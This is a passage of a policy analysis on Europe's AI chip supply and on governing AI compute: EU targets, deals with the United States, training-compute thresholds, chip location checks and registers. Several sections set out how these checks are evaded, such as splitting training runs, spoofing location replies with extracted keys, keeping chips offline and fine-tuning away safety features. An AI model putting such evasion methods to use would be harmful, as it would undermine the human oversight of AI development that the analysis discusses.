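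At the end of November 2026, the EU's special envoy for industrial AI went further, proposing to raise Europe's share of the world's computing capacity to 15% by 2030. *Europe must seize opportunity of AI to drive growth, says EU's AI envoy* (EUbusiness, November 2026) reports that the envoy wants to concentrate on sectors such as health, manufacturing and robotics.

Like the 20% target for chips, this is a share of a fast-growing total. The research group Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the world had AI chips equivalent to more than 15 million H100s. If the seven gigafactories would more than double the EU's capacity, the EU can have at most about 5% of that total. A 15% share of the January total would be 2.25 million H100-equivalents, almost four times the minimum size of all seven gigafactories combined. If the world total quadrupled by 2030, a 15% share would be 9 million, fifteen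 times their minimum size. At the gigafactories' planned cost per unit, 9 million would cost €450 billion, although newer chips should lower the price.

The 15% goal is easier to get close to than the 20% target for chips, because companies can build a data centre in about two years and buy the processors. But a share of capacity is a poor measure of security. An American company's data centre in Ireland would count towards a share based on location, even if Europeans could not use it in a crisis. A more useful target would count only the capacity that European operators could keep running under an export ban.

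### Agreements with the United States

The EU has also tried to secure supply by agreement. The joint statement of August 2025 included $40 billion of intended chip purchases and capped American tariffs on European semiconductors at 15%, according to Nextgov's *US and EU agree to trade framework prioritizing secure chip sales* (2025). The EU also agreed to match American security requirements meant to prevent "technology leakage to destinations of concern" (quoted in Bermingham, 2025, *EU to curb AI chip flows to China*).

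CEPA's *What the US-EU $40 Billion Chip Deal Means* calls the purchase promise aspirational and notes that it names no buyer, number of chips or date. This makes it easy for Europe to keep, since private data centres would probably have bought many of these chips anyway. But it also gives the EU no fixed quantity that it could demand in a shortage.

In June 2026 the EU joined Pax Silica, a US-led group that aims to secure supply chains for AI. The Commission took part on the understanding that the August 2025 statement guarantees Europe's access to advanced chips, according to Agence Europe's *EU Member States set to authorise Commission*. That reading is generous, because the statement contains no delivery commitments. Membership also leaves each side's export controls untouched, so the United States could still restrict chip exports to Europe, which is what worries European governments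 most.

The United Arab Emirates negotiated much more specific terms. In May 2025 it agreed with the United States on a campus of AI data centres in Abu Dhabi with a planned power capacity of 5 gigawatts, more than thirty times that of a large European gigafactory. Reuters reported a preliminary understanding that the country could import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced processors a year. About a fifth would go to the Emirati company G42 and the rest to American companies operating there. In return, the UAE promised to finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those at home, align its security rules with American ones, and keep the chips from reaching China.

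Delivery was slower than the announcement suggested. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 processors, about a third of G42's reported annual share. European buyers face no national limits at present, so in normal times their position is better than the UAE's. In a shortage or a political dispute, the UAE could cite an agreed quantity, but the US government could still withhold the licences the UAE needs to buy the chips.

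### Sovereignty or mutual dependence

Supporters of a more complete European supply chain first point to the risk of blackmail. In its proposal for Chips Act 2.0, the Commission warns that regions without their own capabilities may come to rely on "components that others may restrict or condition". It wants AI chips to be made in Europe, but does not want to close Europe's markets.

Their best argument is that mutual dependence protects Europe only if Europe can credibly threaten to retaliate. ASML could stop servicing its machines, but that would reduce production at TSMC, which makes the chips Europe needs. Refusing to sell new machines would take years to hurt the United States, while an American ban would immediately stop Europe's data centres from growing. The EU also couldn't make such a threat itself, because the Dutch and American governments control ASML's exports. Europe would not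 need to threaten anyone to benefit from its own source of AI chips.

The German Marshall Fund, which favours mutual dependence, replies that no country can achieve complete sovereignty over chips. Intel alone claims 10,000 suppliers. The US official Jacob Helberg, a main architect of Pax Silica, also argues that "digital sovereignty" would lead countries to duplicate each other's investments, according to Brussels Report's *EU joins US-led Pax Silica initiative* (2026). Helberg's government has an interest in this argument, since American companies would lose sales if other countries made their own chips. But he is right about duplication, because many small national fabs would each struggle to find customers.

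The strongest argument for mutual dependence is that a partial supply chain gives little protection. If Europe spent $25 billion on a fab but still lacked memory, a memory supplier could stop production as effectively as a processor supplier can today. Europe would have to fill every gap before it was safe from an export ban, and filling each one would cost billions more. Von der Leyen has said that Europe needs at least €500 billion for its wider goal of technological sovereignty, more than thirty times the chip aid approved since 2023.

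For the next several years this argument is stronger, because no European fab could deliver in time. But instead of relying on goodwill, a European government can own enough installed computing power to keep essential services running, store spares for it, and ask for a firm commitment in return for cooperation. The EU did not get such a commitment in August 2025, but the dispute over the MATCH Act gives it another opportunity, because the United States now wants Europe to restrict ASML's sales further.

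## What chip policy means for the oversight of AI computing

An AI gigafactory with 100,000 H100-equivalents could complete a training run of 10²⁵ operations, the size at which the EU's AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models, in about four days. Governments are helping to pay for these sites to secure a supply of computing power, but the sites could also help them oversee AI. An authority that knows where the chips are can ask who is using them and for what. Who makes, sells and hosts the chips partly determines how easily it can find out.

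### Why chips make oversight easier

Sastry and colleagues base the case for compute governance on four properties of AI chips: they are easy to detect, easy to withhold, easy to count, and made by few companies. A cluster of 20,000 H100s, for example, is easy to detect because it draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling. Two customers cannot use the same computing power at once, whereas anyone can copy a published algorithm. A rule that binds the few chipmakers reaches nearly every chip.

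A regulator could also oversee AI chips without covering the chips in phones and cars, because AI chips are a small share of the total. In 2022 they made up less than 1% of all chips at 7 nm or below and about one in 400,000 chips of any kind.

Sastry and colleagues describe three uses for this control. Governments could learn who uses the most computing power by making cloud companies report their largest customers. They could give more computing power to projects they consider beneficial and withhold it from developers who break safety rules. The most drastic proposals would build enforcement into the chip. It might stop working unless a regulator renewed its licence, or be unable to start a large training run until several parties had approved it. Sastry and colleagues call this last idea speculative and think only extreme risks could justify it.

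The proposals for overseeing AI computing focus on training because oversight becomes harder once a model exists. A developer needs thousands of chips to train a leading model but far fewer to run a copy, and someone who steals the model doesn't need a training site.

### What weakens the case

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations (single additions or multiplications). Sastry and colleagues use a maximum speed of 990 trillion operations a second for an H100 and assume that it runs at 30% of that speed. At that rate, 10²⁵ operations would take about 9.4 million processor-hours, or three months on 4,300 processors. This would cost about $19 million at the rental price of $2 per processor-hour assumed earlier.

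Better algorithms reduce the number of processors needed to reach a given capability. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. The table applies both rates to the 4,300 processors.

| Years later | H100s needed if compute falls 3-fold a year | If it falls 60-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,300 | 4,300 |
| 1 | 1,400 | 72 |
| 2 | 480 | 1 |
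| 3 | 160 | Less than 1 |

At the slower rate, a regulator could still find the necessary cluster after three years, though it would have to look for much smaller sites. At the faster rate, compute governance would stop working for this level of capability within two years. The estimates differ so much that any fixed threshold needs regular review, and the Commission has the power to change the threshold in the AI Act.

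Sastry and colleagues anticipated this objection. They argue that efficiency gains reduce the compute needed for existing capabilities, but the developers of the most capable models also use the new algorithms and still buy as much compute as they can. Compute therefore remains a good guide to who is at the frontier. Whether this answer is enough depends on which models are dangerous. If only the newest ones are, a rising threshold can keep track of them. But if danger begins at a fixed level of capability, such as competent help with biological weapons, controlling compute can only delay it. Narrow models are already a problem for compute thresholds. The protein-folding model AlphaFold 2 needed less than 10²³ operations, a hundredth of the threshold.

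Developers can also spread training across several locations. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes runs that one organisation divides among its own clusters from runs to which many volunteers contribute chips. Both make training harder to detect and shut down, and a developer could deliberately split a run to stay below a reporting limit. The paper still considers export controls useful, because a divided run also needs chips.

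The growing use of compute after training is a harder problem for the AI Act. Models now often work through many steps or try several answers before they reply, which improves the result without adding to the compute used in training. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, warns that rapid growth in this use of compute could derail regulation based on training-compute thresholds and reduce the need for power-intensive data centres. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) reports that running models already takes about four times as much compute as training them. The paper also identifies an opportunity for oversight, because heavy users may have to rent computing from cloud companies, which can check their identity.

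A company that serves millions of people needs a great many chips, but it can spread them across dozens of ordinary data centres. Regulators would then learn more from knowing how many chips each company controls in total than from watching individual buildings. A threshold for running models would not solve the problem by itself. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that efficiency gains would erode it just as they erode training thresholds.

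Finally, a developer can start from someone else's model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model with further training, typically takes less than 1% of the compute used to train the original model. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a model normally takes on the developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of that original compute. Most fine-tuning uses far less than a third, including some that removes a model's safety features.

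### Does another fab mean another veto?

If only Taiwan made AI chips, regulators would need the cooperation of just one government to count or restrict them. Each new producing country adds a government that could refuse. If each government independently has a 90% chance of accepting a proposed rule, the chance that all of them accept it is 73% with three governments and 59% with five. On this reasoning, subsidies that make supply more secure by spreading production to more countries also make oversight harder.

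The argument depends on three conditions: a government controls the chips made on its territory, its plants could keep making them if other governments withdrew their help, and it might want different rules. A leading-edge TSMC fab in Dresden would hardly meet the second condition, because it would still need foreign software, memory and packaging. If Germany rejected a limit that the other governments had agreed on, they could stop the plant from producing finished AI processors.

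Germany would gain the power to halt production but could not continue it alone. The Dutch government was in a similar position with Nexperia when it could not get the company's chips out of China. One more TSMC fab in Europe would therefore have little effect on attempts to deny anyone chips.

A leading-edge fab in Europe would matter more for counting AI chips. Only German or EU law could oblige a plant in Dresden to open its production records to inspectors, and an international register that left out one leading-edge fab would have a serious gap. This kind of oversight would therefore need European consent, which could slow an agreement but would also make it harder for Washington to write the rules alone and use them for commercial advantage.

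An independent supply chain is the greater threat to control. If China can make competitive AI chips with its own machines, no combination of Western and Taiwanese vetoes will stop it. Export controls encourage China to try, as Sastry and colleagues warned. Japan's Rapidus does not have an independent supply chain, because it uses ASML's machines and a process from IBM. The number of countries that could still make an AI chip if the others stopped cooperating is a better measure of how far control has spread than the number with a fab. At present, perhaps no more than one country could do so.

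Concentrated chip production does not guarantee control over who gets the chips. TSMC came under investigation after some of its advanced chips turned up inside Huawei's Ascend 910B processor, according to FDD Action (2026). Despite its near-monopoly on the process, TSMC did not stop its chips from reaching a company it was forbidden to supply. A foundry knows who placed an order, but that customer may be buying for someone else.

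### Rules and proposals in late 2026

| Tool | Who has to act | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, threshold of 10²⁵ operations | Model developers | In force |
| EU energy reporting, from 500 kilowatts of computing equipment | Data-centre operators | In force, but does not count AI chips |
| US reporting of very large clusters and training runs | Their owners and developers | Revoked in January 2025 |
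| US licences for large-scale remote use by Chinese companies | Cloud and data-centre operators | In force since November |
| Chip Security Act | Exporters of American AI chips | Bill before Congress |
| Licences to operate advanced AI chips | Chip users | Bill planned for 2027 |
| International chip register | Makers, sellers and resellers | Proposal only |

A developer whose model passes the AI Act's threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks. It must also test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine developers for breaking them since August 2026. But the Act does not require the owner of the chips to report anything, so if a developer did not report a large training run, the Commission would have no independent record to check.

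The United States briefly had such a record. An executive order of October 2023 made companies report large computing clusters and any training run above 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. President Trump revoked the order, and American policy has since focused on keeping chips and computing power from China.

The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require exported AI chips to have a security mechanism that can reveal whether someone has diverted them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026 (wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*). A week earlier, prosecutors had indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026).

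On 3 December Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to add the bill to the annual defence bill, along with the MATCH Act and a ban on selling Nvidia's Blackwell processors to China. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that this was the last approval the bills' supporters needed. Both chambers still had to pass the defence bill.

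The version the committee approved is weaker than its reputation as a chip-tracking law suggests. A draft amendment (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) would have required every covered chip to permit location checks before export. The later text lets the Commerce Department choose among several methods, including audits at the buyer's site, and gives it a year to impose them. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the audits need only be "periodic". An operator who knows when inspectors are coming can move smuggled chips out, or borrow chips to fill an empty rack. Rehman disclaims legal expertise, but the objection is sound, and the department could address it by ordering inspections at short notice.

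### How a location check works

A location check uses the fact that no signal travels faster than light. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends the answer back, and the server measures how long this takes:

*greatest possible distance = round-trip time × signal speed ÷ 2*

Light travels about 200 kilometres through glass fibre in a millisecond. If a server in Frankfurt sends a chip a message and receives the reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away, or 1,500 if the signal went by radio, which is faster. A chip in Shanghai, about 8,800 kilometres from Frankfurt, could not have replied in time.

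Delays can make a chip look farther from the server than it is, but never nearer. A smuggler therefore cannot fake a location in Frankfurt just by routing the signal through a computer there. An honest operator with a slow network may fail a check, so the server should repeat the measurement and keep the fastest result. Using several servers in different cities can narrow down the chip's location further.

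The location check is accurate enough to identify a chip's country in most cases, as the former engineer Tim Fist explains in TechSpot. It does not work at a border, where a chip would give practically the same reading in the Estonian town of Narva as in the Russian town of Ivangorod across the river. The check also does not identify the user. A Chinese company that rents processors in Malaysia passes it, because the chips are where they should be.

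Someone with physical access to the chip may also manage to extract its key and use a cheap computer in an approved country to respond in its place. A simpler way to evade the check is to keep the chip offline. Inspectors would then have to investigate chips that don't respond, although some banks and armed forces disconnect their systems for good reasons. Location checks are most useful for helping a small inspectorate decide where to go first. That would still help, because the US export control bureau has very few resources for tracing smuggled goods through many countries, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

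Tracking AI chips seems technically feasible. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, notes that developers have demonstrated the method on H100s, and Google's parent company reportedly tracks its own AI chips in a similar way (Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*). But the American chip industry's association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

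Congressman Bill Foster, a physicist who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him that chip tracking is feasible: "yeah, of course we can do this". Foster has an interest in the bill and no written record of what they said, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). But Nvidia's conduct supports his account. On 30 November it announced that specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States must install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for American government audits.

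### Privacy, security and trust in the supplier

Knowing which country a data-centre processor is in reveals almost nothing about any private person. Tools that monitor what a chip is calculating raise a much stronger privacy objection, because customers' data and trade secrets pass through the chip. Sastry and colleagues suggest exempting consumer hardware and small-scale users, and designing checks that reveal to the regulator only whether a company has complied.

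Security is a better reason for caution. A list of every large cluster would attract spies, and in a war it would show an enemy what to attack. Chips that a regulator can switch off are riskier, since a hacker who took over the mechanism could shut down hospitals and banks along with AI laboratories. Foster's planned bill would move towards such chips by requiring a valid licence before an advanced processor could connect. A location check without a switch-off function avoids most of this danger, and governments could adopt it separately.

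For Europe, the hardest question is whether to trust the supplier and its government. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected back doors in its H20 processor. Nvidia denied that there were any. European governments are on better terms with Washington, but they also cannot easily verify what data the software on an American chip sends, or to whom.

If Nvidia applied its new requirement to the gigafactories, these supposedly sovereign sites would have to run software designed to support American audits. The bill could also disadvantage them. A July 2025 version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), would have let companies headquartered in the United States certify their own chips but required European operators to accept audits or electronic checks.

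Europe could reasonably ask to run some of the servers that measure location and to have its own experts inspect the software. Who owns a server doesn't affect the physics of the measurement, so the United States would lose little accuracy by sharing the checks. Shared checks would let European authorities see the results and make it harder for Washington to collect more than it had announced.

### Could Europe keep a register of AI chips?

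The Commission's record of monitoring the chip industry is discouraging. It tracked subsidised factories through press releases, and companies withheld the supply data it asked for. American authorities do no better with AI chips. According to TechSpot, the US export control bureau does not know where the chips are.

The EU has few enough AI chips to keep a register of them. It probably has fewer than 600,000 H100-equivalents, and a server usually holds eight processors, so a register might cover about 75,000 machines. By comparison, European authorities register more than 10 million new cars every year. The Commission's difficulty with the factories was that companies had no legal duty to report and it had too few staff to follow up.

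Sastry and colleagues propose a register in which each chip would have a unique identifier, and makers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer. Auditors could then compare the register with the chips installed in data centres. Europe makes no AI chips for data centres, so it would have to get sales records from Nvidia and AMD or collect the data from importers and operators.

Oversight could start from existing energy rules, which already require data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy use each year. A site with about 400 H100s reaches that level. Training a model at the AI Act's threshold in three months would take 4,300 processors and some 5.5 megawatts, so adding a question about AI chips to the report would reveal any single site able to do it. A developer could still hide by dividing the processors among about a dozen smaller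 sites. The stockpile of 10,000 spare processors that would help to secure Europe's supply uses no electricity, so only a register of the chips themselves would show it.

### Duties attached to public money

Subsidy contracts can impose obligations on chipmakers, such as ESMC's duty to accept priority orders or the American limits on expansion in China. A government could also require a subsidised foundry to record the identity and first buyer of every AI chip, and to check who is really behind an order. It should write these requirements into the contract before it pays.

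Such a clause would achieve little for now, since no subsidised European plant can make these chips. The proposed open foundry could make them, but it may never be built, and buyers who disliked its conditions could order from Taiwan. Contracts with data centres are more promising. Gigafactory operators already have to screen their users, and EuroHPC could also require them to report any customer whose training run passes the AI Act's threshold. The Commission could compare those reports with the notifications it receives from developers, which would give it an independent check that the AI Act does not provide.

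A reporting duty in gigafactory contracts would cover only the companies that want public money. A developer who preferred not to be reported could rent from a private data centre, so the duty would eventually have to apply to every large operator. Starting with contracts would at least show what the reports cost and whether anyone reads them.

### What ASML's position is worth

The Dutch government decides on export licences for ASML's machines under American pressure, so Europe has less influence over how governments use the chip supply to oversee AI than ASML's monopoly should give it. The latest version of the MATCH Act would reduce that influence further. Faisal reports that negotiators dropped an outright ban on servicing restricted machines in China, but ASML would need American permission to service them. American officials would then decide individual cases that the Dutch government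 now decides.

Control of a chokepoint gives a government influence only if it can refuse to supply others. The Netherlands can block sales of its chipmaking machines, but so can the United States, and the EU has no say over the export licences. Europe's influence therefore lies mainly in withholding cooperation. The United States would find it much harder to inspect European data centres, or to check whether a European register is accurate, without help from European authorities.

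That help gives European governments some bargaining power. The United States wants tighter limits on ASML's exports and better information about where American chips go, while European governments want a dependable supply of processors and a role in running the checks. So far, European governments have negotiated over machine exports without asking for either in return.
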